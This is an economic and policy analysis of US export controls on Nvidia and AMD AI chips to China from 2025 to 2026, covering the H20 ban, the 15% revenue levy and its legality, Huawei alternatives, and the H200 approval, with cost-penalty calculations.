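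Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, which expected a charge of up to $800 million. The government's stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This reason fits poorly with the existing supercomputer rule, which is based on arithmetic performance, the H20's weak point. The restriction on memory bandwidth makes more sense as a response to IFP and Somala's argument that the H20 was too useful for inference.

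### What the ban cost Nvidia

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some materials, and the actual charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. The charge consisted of $1.9 billion for H20 inventory and $2.6 billion for supplies that Nvidia had already committed to buy. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the government had given the company no grace period to sell its inventory.

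Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the ban, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. At IFP's estimate of $11,500 per chip, that means Chinese buyers received about 400,000 H20s and lost about 900,000 by late July. Some of the lost orders were probably for stockpiling. Heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more H20s that year to run DeepSeek's models, and that they may also have ordered more because they expected a ban.

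### How a letter differs from a published threshold

BIS uses this kind of notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, to tell a company that specific products need a licence, even if they are below every published limit. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), BIS sometimes sends such letters before it changes the general rules, as it did with chip companies in 2022. The lawyer in the article complained that the restrictions don't appear on the public control list and that a company may receive a letter when its competitor does not.

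A published threshold applies to every exporter and gives chip designers an exact target. For example, the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. Nvidia could design a chip to 20,900 and 6,400 and know that it qualified for the more lenient licensing policy. The April 2025 letter used the H20 as the upper limit but included no formula for how far below it a new chip had to be.

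Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the earnings call that the company could not "reduce Hopper further to comply". Nvidia could presumably have built a Hopper chip with less memory bandwidth, but the quarterly report suggests the difficulty was making one both competitive and acceptable to the US government.

A letter also works faster. BIS had planned 30 days' notice for its October 2023 rule, but the H20 restriction applied at once.

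Restricting a company by letter may still leave gaps in the general rules for companies that received no letter. Freifeld and Potkin reported one case for Reuters in 2026, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The department had opened a gap for these sales in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing a broader rule. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because a letter already required it to get a licence. But according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips this way, "very likely at scale". Both statements could be true if server makers that had received no letter resold Nvidia's chips, but that is a guess.

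### The penalty when no suitable chip is on legal sale

Until April 2025, the extra cost of computing under US export limits usually depended on Nvidia's latest chip for China. After the ban on the H20, Nvidia could not legally sell any data-centre chip in China that was designed to fall just within an export limit. The extra cost then depended on the cheapest source of computing that still had capacity.

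The penalty therefore differed between companies. A company with enough H20s in its data centres could continue as before, but one that needed more had to find another source, and then a more expensive one each time a source ran out. The penalty was undefined for a company that could find no source.

| Source | Price | Performance | Estimated quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | Already paid | H20, H800 and A800 | About 1 million Nvidia chips delivered in 2024, then about 400,000 H20s in early 2025 |
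| Huawei Ascend 910C | About $26,000 | 60% of an H100 in a reported inference test | 200,000 to 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
| Overseas rental | About $5.16 an hour for a B300 in late 2025 | Full speed | Possibly enough to add over 60% to China's computing power |
| Smuggled chips | Foreign price plus a markup | Full speed | Tens of thousands in 2024 |

#### Chips already in China

The estimate of a million legally delivered chips comes from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Nvidia sold 400,000 H20s at $11,500 each in the ten weeks before the ban, about twice the 2024 rate. These chips reduced the ban's effect, but a fast-growing company would soon have used all their capacity.

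China's total stock is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and reports that two independent calculations, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the computing needed to train and run China's models, gave nearly the same number. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand calculation depends on an assumption about how heavily companies use their chips. Its minimum was 558,000 H100-equivalents, which becomes 2.8 million if companies use 20% of their total capacity, as ChinaTalk assumed, but 1.4 million if they use 40%.

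#### Huawei's Ascend 910C

The 910C was Huawei's best AI chip in 2025. Blablová and Rahman list its speed as 752 trillion operations a second in FP16, or 76% of an H100's, and its memory bandwidth as 3.2 terabytes a second. Their performance-per-dollar figure implies a price of about $26,000, though they estimated prices that manufacturers did not publish.

The 910C is widely said to deliver 60% of the H100's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes the figure to DeepSeek's researchers and says that it applies to inference and that hand-written software could improve it. The evidence is thin. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces the figure to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt, and XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* says that the DeepSeek reports have since disappeared. Still, 60% is plausible,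 because the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would each suggest a higher figure, and less mature software would be expected to lower it.

Others have applied the 60% figure beyond the original result. Blablová and Rahman use it to estimate the 910C's real arithmetic speed, although an inference result doesn't necessarily apply to training. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, uses it to compare the 910C with the H100 in the main text but with the H200 in an appendix. The H200 has faster memory, so 60% of its performance would be a better result for Huawei.

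The table below applies the cluster method from the first section to the H20 and the 910C. It assumes prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $35,000 for a B200, the Blackwell chip on sale abroad when the ban began. Training uses FP16, and memory bandwidth determines the speed of text generation.

| Compute penalty | H20 | 910C, from its specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Training, compared with H100 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
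| Training, compared with B200 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Generating text, compared with H100 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Generating text, compared with B200 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

If the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, its inference penalty compared with the H100 rises to 1.7. Its training penalties double for developers who use FP8 on other chips, because the 910C doesn't support FP8 natively. Even with doubled penalties, it looks cheaper than the H20 for training.

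Few companies could get that saving in practice. Huawei's software, CANN, is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman say that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

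This had begun to change by 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*, the team used at least 1,000 of the chips. Post-training follows the main training run and usually needs much less computing, so this result doesn't show that the 910C could replace Nvidia's chips for that run.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs with fast optical links. *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Huawei found in a paper with the startup SiliconFlow that the CloudMatrix 384 could outperform systems of H800s and H100s running DeepSeek-R1. The comparison measures speed, and a faster system can still cost more per token.

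#### How many chips Huawei could make

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 vary by a factor of four. McGuire cites a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips for China and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. McGuire had used the same number as a deliberately extreme assumption and found that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

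Memory was the main bottleneck in producing Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, could supply tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced capacity to make them. But advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce because of the US export ban of December 2024 and because Chinese manufacturers could make very little. Huawei relied on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled in.

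For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei AI chips:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 4.0 |

Epoch AI estimates the chips' combined computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory than HBM because Huawei can't get enough HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, the part of inference that depends on computing power.

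The 950 series has a lower TPP than the 910C, and McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make powerful chips in China. Epoch AI similarly says that Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, and that Huawei made the new ones smaller so that fewer would be defective. But the 950 does support FP8, in which it performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second. This makes it faster than the 910C for developers who can use that format.

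Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in late 2026, and no reliable price for it exists. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, arithmetic would cost 3.4 times as much on the Huawei chip in FP4 and about 2.3 times as much in FP8, while memory bandwidth would cost the same. A buyer would still have to connect twice as many chips to match the B300's bandwidth, so generating text would cost about 1.2 times as much if each 950DT server draws half the power of a B300 server.

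#### Renting chips abroad

When Nvidia stopped selling the H20, Chinese companies could still legally rent better chips in other countries through the cloud because, as McGuire notes, US controls only stopped them from owning such chips. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power.

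The penalty depends on whether a foreign competitor would rent or build its own data centre. If it would rent, both companies pay about the same and the penalty is close to 1. If it would build, the best available figure is CloudWalk's 2023 estimate, which implies a penalty of 1.5 to 2. Renting abroad suits training, because a developer can send the data once and wait for the result. It suits services with users in China less well, because every request has to go abroad, which adds delay and may conflict with rules on customer data.

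#### Smuggled chips

Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is far fewer than the million delivered legally, though each smuggled chip could do far more arithmetic than an H20.

Prices for smuggled servers are hard to verify. If a server costs 50% more than it would abroad, and networking and power cost the same, the penalty is 0.71 × 1.5 + 0.29, or 1.36. At double the foreign price, it is 1.71. Both would be much lower than the H20's training penalty, so a large company's main difficulty would have been finding enough chips.

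### Why the ban affected inference more than training

Banning a chip raises the extra cost of computing only for work that the chip did more cheaply than any alternative. The H20 was already a poor choice for training, and a company could instead use its H800s, rent chips abroad or, if it could manage the software, buy from Huawei. But the H20 was usually the cheapest option for generating text, and the specifications of Huawei's 910C suggest that switching to it would more than double the cost.

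Rental prices show the same pattern. At IFP's median price of $5.16 an hour for a B300 and StepFun's price of $0.80 for an H20, a unit of FP8 arithmetic costs 58% less on the B300 than on the H20, but a unit of memory bandwidth costs 3.2 times as much. A company that switched from H20s to rented B300s would therefore pay less for training but more for generating text when memory bandwidth limits the speed.

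Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in all of 2026. The roughly 900,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell by late July 2025 would have had about 95% as much total memory bandwidth, but only 16% as much processing power. The ban also stopped Chinese buyers from legally importing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in H20s, just as Huawei was running short of it.

DeepSeek's models are a partial exception because they need more arithmetic than the H20 handles well. At the prices above, arithmetic costs about 11% less on the 910C than on the H20, even if the H20 uses FP8. A company running DeepSeek-V3 on well-optimised Huawei software might have lost little from the ban, but one running Alibaba's Qwen3, which depends more on memory bandwidth, would have lost much more.

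The higher cost of inference also affected training. The *StreamRL* experiment showed that H20s made reinforcement learning cheaper. A company that could not buy more H20s had to generate the text for reinforcement learning on other chips, and if it used its H800s, it had fewer left for training.

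## The H20's return with a 15% payment to Washington, and Beijing's refusal, 2025

In July 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it could resume sales of the H20, three months after stopping them. AMD received the same assurance for its MI308. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the reversal followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing. In August, the administration added the condition that the two companies pay the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

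Hardly any H20s reached China under this arrangement, mainly because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy them.

### What Nvidia sold and what the government could collect

The US government began reviewing licence applications in late July. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Colette Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. She thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if geopolitical problems eased. At $11,500 per chip, that would be about 170,000 to 430,000 chips, with $300 million to $750 million going to the government as its 15% share.

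By November Nvidia had sold about $50 million of H20s under the licences. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report for the year ending 25 January 2026, put the total at about $60 million. That is roughly 5,200 chips, or just over 1% of the number Nvidia had sold in the quarter before the April ban.

The 15% seems never to have become a written rule. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter ending in July, Nvidia said that US officials expected to receive 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Three months later Nvidia said officials expected "15% or more" and still had not published a regulation. By August 2026 the company no longer mentioned the arrangement when it described its export risks. None of these accounts mentions a payment. If Nvidia did pay 15% of $60 million, the government received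 $9 million.

The lack of a written rule may have delayed sales. CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report, lists the unsettled details of the payment among the reasons shipments had not started by mid-September.

AMD still sold chips to China despite the prospect of paying 15%. It reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, more than six times what Nvidia earned from H20s under its licences. At 15%, AMD would have owed about $58 million.

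Kress said that Nvidia had also sold about $650 million of H20s in the quarter ending in July to one customer outside China that faced no export restrictions. That customer could presumably have bought better chips, so the sale fits the earlier finding that the H20 was good value for some inference. Nvidia may also have offered a discount, since it had already written the chips off.

### Who would have borne the 15%

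A 15% payment on an $11,500 chip is $1,725. This adds to the extra cost of computing only if Nvidia raises the price instead of taking the payment out of its own revenue.

Raising the price by $1,725 would not fully compensate Nvidia, because the government would also take 15% of the increase. To keep $11,500 per chip, Nvidia would have to charge $11,500 ÷ 0.85, or about $13,530. The table compares H20s with B200s at $35,000 each, using the previous section's method and assumptions.

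| Who bears the levy | Price to buyer | Nvidia keeps | Government receives | Training penalty | Text generation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $11,500 | $9,775 | $1,725 | 7.0 | 0.92 |
| Each bears half | $12,430 | $10,570 | $1,860 | 7.3 | 0.96 |
| Buyer | $13,530 | $11,500 | $2,030 | 7.6 | 1.00 |

If the buyer bears the whole levy, the chip costs 18% more, but the penalty rises by only about 9%, because servers make up about half the cost of an H20 cluster and the levy doesn't change the cost of networking or power.

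Few companies would have bought H20s mainly for training, because Huawei's 910C already had a lower training penalty on paper, about 2.4. For text generation, the H20 would have cost about half as much as the 910C, even with the full levy.

#### Why Nvidia would probably have absorbed most of it

Nvidia had already made many H20s and written them off. If selling one more chip costs almost nothing, the most profitable price is the same whether the seller keeps all of the revenue or 85% of it, so the 15% levy would have given Nvidia no reason to raise the price of its existing stock.

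New chips are different because Nvidia has to pay to make them. Suppose, for illustration, that an H20 costs $5,000 to produce. Giving up 15% of revenue would then affect Nvidia's pricing as much as a rise in that cost to $5,882. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a dominant seller passes on half of a cost increase to buyers, which would raise the price here by about $440, or 4%.

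The limited evidence on actual prices supports the same conclusion. In September 2025, CP24 reported that the H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000, about the same as estimates from before the ban. With so few sales, that range may reflect asking prices more than what buyers paid. In November, Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the fee.

The best evidence comes from a later charge, the 25% tariff on the H200. In its report for the quarter ending in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of that tariff on to customers. It had made few sales, and the Chinese government was pressing buyers not to buy, which would have given them more bargaining power.

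*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues instead that Chinese companies would almost certainly accept paying an extra 15% or 25% for powerful chips. Some might well have done so, because generating text cost much more on the alternatives. But Nvidia's experience with the H200 is a better guide than a prediction, so the first row of the table is probably closest to what buyers would have faced.

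### Was the payment an illegal export tax?

Under the US Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, considered the 15% payment effectively an export tax, though neither the companies nor the administration called it one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the Supreme Court has read the clause broadly.

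Courts distinguish a tax on exports from a fee for a government service. Dong, a lawyer, explains that courts look at whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods, and how closely it matches the service provided. A charge of 15% of revenue depends entirely on value. On the sales that Kress thought possible, it would have raised hundreds of millions of dollars in a single quarter, an amount with no plausible connection to the cost of reviewing licence applications.

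The constitutional argument is weaker because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. If they go directly to China, they may not count as exports "from any State". Dong expects the government to argue this, and says the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The lawyer Clark Packard, also of the Cato Institute, raised another possible defence in Reason (2025), which is that the clause restricts Congress, but the president imposed this charge. He added that a president levying taxes is a more basic problem, since the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

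The stronger objection seems to be that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application. Neither defence addresses this ban, which, as the Cato Institute pointed out, applies wherever the chips are shipped from.

The administration publicly defended the deal mostly on security grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued these particular chips raised no national security concerns and called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow. President Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, according to Fortune (2025).

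That answer explains why the government might allow the sales, but not what entitles it to a share of the money. It also undermines the licence requirement, since it is hard to see why Nvidia should need a licence to sell a chip that poses no security risk. Without that requirement, the government would have nothing to charge for. The administration later used an import duty instead to charge for the H200, which Heise's *AI Chips for China* describes as a way around the ban on export taxes.

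The Cato Institute doubted that anyone would challenge the payment in court soon. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grievance, but they also wanted the licences. Dong argues that competitors, cloud companies and even Chinese buyers could sue, though she thinks the buyers would have no interest in it. The buyers had little to gain, since a ruling against the levy would have reduced their costs by 8% at most.

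### The RTX Pro 6000D

While H20 sales were blocked, Nvidia developed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. It is a cut-down version of a Blackwell graphics card for workstations and servers, and Nvidia intended it mainly for inference. It began shipping in September 2025.

#### Designed for a limit on memory bandwidth

CP24 gives the card's memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under a limit of 1,400 that it attributes to the April restrictions. Nvidia's own descriptions of those restrictions don't mention that limit and refer only to the H20's bandwidth, which is 4,000 gigabytes a second. If the limit was 1,400, the government set it far below the bandwidth of the chip it wanted to stop, and Nvidia again designed a product to fall just within the limit.

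Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives a higher bandwidth of 1,570 gigabytes a second, which would exceed the reported limit. The teardown found 28 memory chips instead of 32. At the ordinary card's memory speed, 28 chips would deliver 1,570 gigabytes a second, while running them 11% slower would give 1,398. Nvidia may have slowed the memory to comply, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company has not published formal specifications. Nvidia also cut the number of cores by 17%.

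The card uses GDDR7, the memory found in gaming cards, instead of HBM. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) reported in May that Nvidia had planned to use HBM but dropped it after the April restrictions.

Switching from HBM to GDDR7 makes sense under a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes a second, because HBM's main advantage is speed that Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Two of the H100's five HBM stacks would almost reach the limit but hold only 32 gigabytes. The RTX Pro 6000D's GDDR7 holds 84 gigabytes, runs at about the same speed and is cheaper.

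#### What buyers thought of the price

The card cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). Two people with knowledge of the purchasing discussions told Reuters that buyers thought this was expensive for what it could do. Compared by memory bandwidth, it was a much worse deal than the H20:

| Chip | Price | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Price per terabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,500 | 4.0 | $2,900 |
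| B200, outside China | $35,000 (assumed) | 8.0 | $4,400 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | $7,000 | 1.4 | $5,000 |
| Huawei 910C | $26,000 (estimated) | 3.2 | $8,100 |

Counting only chip prices, generating text on the RTX Pro 6000D costs 1.14 times as much as on the B200. In a large cluster it would cost about 2.1 times as much, because the buyer has to connect almost six cards for every B200. The cluster estimate assumes that a server of these cards draws 40% as much power as a B200 server.

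The card is also poorly suited to very large models. Eight cards together have 672 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-R1's weights alone would fill almost all of it. Nvidia's servers for this family of cards use PCIe, and Kress said on the August call that NVLink has 14 times the bandwidth.

The RTX 5090, a gaming card that the United States bans from sale to China, was also a cheaper alternative. CP24 reported that it was readily available on the grey market at less than half the price of the RTX Pro 6000D, and that it performed better when buyers tested samples. Buyers willing to use grey-market cards could therefore do the same work for less than half the price, at least with models that fit in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory.

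Some of the largest Chinese technology companies decided not to order the RTX Pro 6000D, which some analysts had expected to sell well. They were also waiting to see whether they could get H20s, or the more powerful B30A that Nvidia hoped to sell. JPMorgan had predicted in August that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million RTX Pro 6000Ds in the second half of 2025. Together, those would have had as much memory bandwidth as about 520,000 H20s, more than half of what Chinese buyers had lost by late July because of the April ban.

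### Beijing's measures against Nvidia's chips

While Washington was reopening sales, Chinese authorities were making it harder for companies to buy. They acted in several ways:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, called Nvidia in over concerns that someone could track H20s or turn them off remotely.
- Officials summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance and asked them to explain why they were buying H20s.
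- On 15 September the antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese law.
- The Cyberspace Administration then reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D*, which traces the news to the Financial Times.

China's security concerns had some basis in American politics, if not in the H20 itself. Members of Congress had proposed requiring certain features in AI chips, and Nvidia said that China's questions about the H20 followed those proposals. Nvidia denied that its chips have built-in vulnerabilities or a "backdoor" for remote access or control. But it also told investors that tracking or shut-off mechanisms, if the US government required them, could make the chips vulnerable. A Chinese buyer could therefore believe Nvidia's denial and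 still worry about future US requirements.

China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on certain terms. In the antitrust case, the regulator found that Nvidia had violated those terms by offering Chinese customers weakened chips, which it considered unfair discrimination. Nvidia had weakened the chips to comply with US law, so it could not satisfy both governments.

Nvidia reported that a Chinese government agency had also endorsed new standards for data-centre chips, based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Strict standards would hurt the H20 in particular, because the US rules had produced a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory. Nvidia considered this a future risk that had not stopped sales.

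IFP gives the promotion of domestic chips as the "ostensible" reason for China's bans on the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. That reason fits the pressure on companies better than the security claims do, since the RTX Pro 6000D, which buyers already considered poor value, was hardly a greater security threat than the Nvidia chips already running in Chinese data centres.

It is difficult to say how much the ban reduced sales of the RTX Pro 6000D. Tom's Hardware suggested that the ban might have been the real reason for the weak demand. But the complaints about price are convincing in themselves, and a company that expected a ban would have had less reason to test samples. For the H20, Nvidia wrote in 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company had been unable to sell its stock.

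### How a ban on buying changes the penalty

It makes no difference to a buyer's costs which government has blocked a sale, but it does matter for judging the US rules. The following figures are for generating text, compared with B200s:

| Situation | Cheapest new data-centre chip | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments allow the H20, and Nvidia absorbs the levy | H20 | 0.9 |
| Both governments allow the H20, and the buyer pays the levy | H20 | 1.0 |
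| Beijing blocks the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D | Huawei 910C | 2.0 |

Washington's levy could have added at most 0.08 to the penalty. Beijing's refusal added about 1.1 for a company that had to buy Huawei chips instead. From August 2025, then, most of the extra cost of generating text on newly bought chips came from Chinese policy, at least for companies that had US licences and could otherwise have bought H20s. (The US controls still contributed indirectly, since they had given Beijing a reason to distrust American supplies.)

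The refusal made little difference to the training penalty, except that developers lost a cheap way to generate text for reinforcement learning.

Companies that had spare H20s, rented chips abroad or bought gaming cards on the grey market could avoid the full penalty of 2.0. AMD's $390 million of sales suggests that Beijing did not block every weakened American chip, or that it blocked some less strictly.

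IFP argued that American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing domestic production, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. If so, Beijing's ban did little to increase Huawei's sales in the short term, and the companies that would have bought H20s had to find computing power elsewhere or do without.

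## The B30A refused and the H200 approved, late 2025 to January 2026

In the second half of 2025, Nvidia hoped to sell China the B30A, a scaled-down chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. The White House refused to allow it in early November. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could instead sell the H200, an unaltered chip from the older Hopper generation. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally fast cluster of B300s, and a cluster of H200s about 50% more.

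The US government therefore allowed the H200, which has a higher training penalty than the B30A. But the gap between the two chips is smaller than the gap in their TPP, and the H200 is better value when memory bandwidth limits speed.

### The B30A, half of a B300

A B300 contains two processors and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) relies on press reports that the B30A would have one processor and four stacks, and therefore half the B300's performance. The reported price was about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300, so two B30As would have cost less than one B300.

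The extra 20% comes from the equipment around the chips. A server with eight H200s cost about ten times as much as one H200, while a server with eight H20s cost about 13 times as much as one H20, because the other parts of a server cost roughly the same whichever chip it holds. IFP applied these multiples to the Blackwell chips and got $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, or 55% as much. It also assumed that the B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power. With the cost shares from the first section, the penalty is:

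2 × (0.71 × 0.55 + 0.19 + 0.10 ÷ 2.4) = 1.24

Networking accounts for 0.19 of the extra 0.24, since the buyer has to connect twice as many chips. The server price is the least certain input. If a B30A server had cost 42% as much as a B300 server, in line with the chip prices, the penalty would have been 1.07.

The B30A's TPP of about 30,000 was more than 18 times the export limit of 1,600 for a chip of its density, so Nvidia needed a political decision to sell it. In August, Trump had said he might agree to a Blackwell with "30% to 50%" taken off, and the B30A would barely have met that description.

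### Why the White House refused one chip and allowed the other

Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October. Huang lobbied for permission to sell Blackwell chips, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI capabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed them. Trump decided not to raise the subject with Xi, according to *Trump officials block Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (2025), an Investing.com article based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

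A week later, Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) cited a report that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit B30A sales. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. Trump said that only the United States should have the most advanced chips.

Selling the H200 did not break that principle, because American companies were already moving to Blackwell. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials saw the chip as a compromise. They thought that selling Blackwells went too far, but that selling nothing would help Huawei sell its own AI chips in China.

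Officials had considered options ranging from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market with American chips. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that Trump chose the H200 after concluding that it posed a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

That fairly describes some Huawei systems, but not its chips. The CloudMatrix 384 gets its speed from connecting 384 chips, and a buyer can connect Nvidia servers too. McGuire notes that, under Huawei's published plans, none of its individual chips would be better than the H200 until late 2027. He also calculates that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

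Another of Trump's reasons concerned Nvidia's earlier chips for China. He accused the Biden administration of making companies spend billions on "'degraded' products that nobody wanted" (The National, 2025). But Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s by April 2025.

#### How different the two chips were

| | B30A (reported) | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 30,000 | 15,832 |
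| FP8 speed, trillion operations a second | 2,250 to 2,500 | 1,979 |
| FP4 arithmetic | yes | no |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Penalty for FP8 training, compared with B300 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Penalty for generating text, compared with B300 | 1.24 | 1.08 |

The B30A has nearly twice the TPP of the H200, but that figure is based on its FP4 speed. In FP8, the B30A is only 14% to 26% faster. This is a range because IFP's reports give slightly different speeds for Blackwell chips in different servers. The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

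The last row uses the same cost method as for training, under the assumption that memory bandwidth alone determines speed. At IFP's prices, generating text would cost 8% more on an H200 cluster than on a B300 cluster, and 24% more on a B30A cluster.

If the aim was to make computing expensive for Chinese developers, refusing the B30A and selling the H200 achieved little at first. The choice makes more sense as a precaution in case training moves to FP4, a 4-bit number format that the B30A supports and the H200 does not. That shift could leave the H200 far behind in training, but not the B30A.

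### The training penalty of the H200

IFP's estimate of around 50% for the H200 starts from the price, speed and power of servers with eight chips each:

| Server | FP8 speed, quadrillion operations a second | Median rental price per hour | Maximum power, kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 16 | $22.58 | 10.2 |
| B200 | 36 | $35.40 | 14.3 |
| B300 | 36 | $41.24 | 15.1 |

Matching one B300 server takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. Each H200 server costs 55% as much as a B300 server and draws 68% as much power. Networking costs the same per server, so the total networking cost is 2.25 times as high.

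| Cost item | Cost of equal FP8 arithmetic on H200s (B300 = 1) | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1.23 | 71% | 0.87 |
| Networking | 2.25 | 19% | 0.43 |
| Energy | 1.52 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Total | | 100% | 1.45 |

The servers cost only 23% more than the B300s they replace. The rest of the extra cost comes from networking and energy, which cost more because there are more servers.

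In FP8, a B200 server is as fast as a B300 server and rents for 14% less. A B200 cluster would therefore cost about 11% less than a B300 cluster for the same FP8 training, and the H200's penalty relative to the B200 would be 1.63. IFP used the B300 because it was Nvidia's flagship, but a foreign competitor that trained only in FP8 would have had good reason to choose the B200.

#### If developers elsewhere train in FP4

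A B300 server performs 108 quadrillion operations a second in FP4, three times its FP8 rate. The H200 does not support FP4 arithmetic. If a foreign developer could do all its training in FP4, a Chinese developer with H200s would need three times as many servers to keep up, and the penalty would be 3 × 1.45, or about 4.4. The B30A supports FP4, so its penalty would stay at 1.24.

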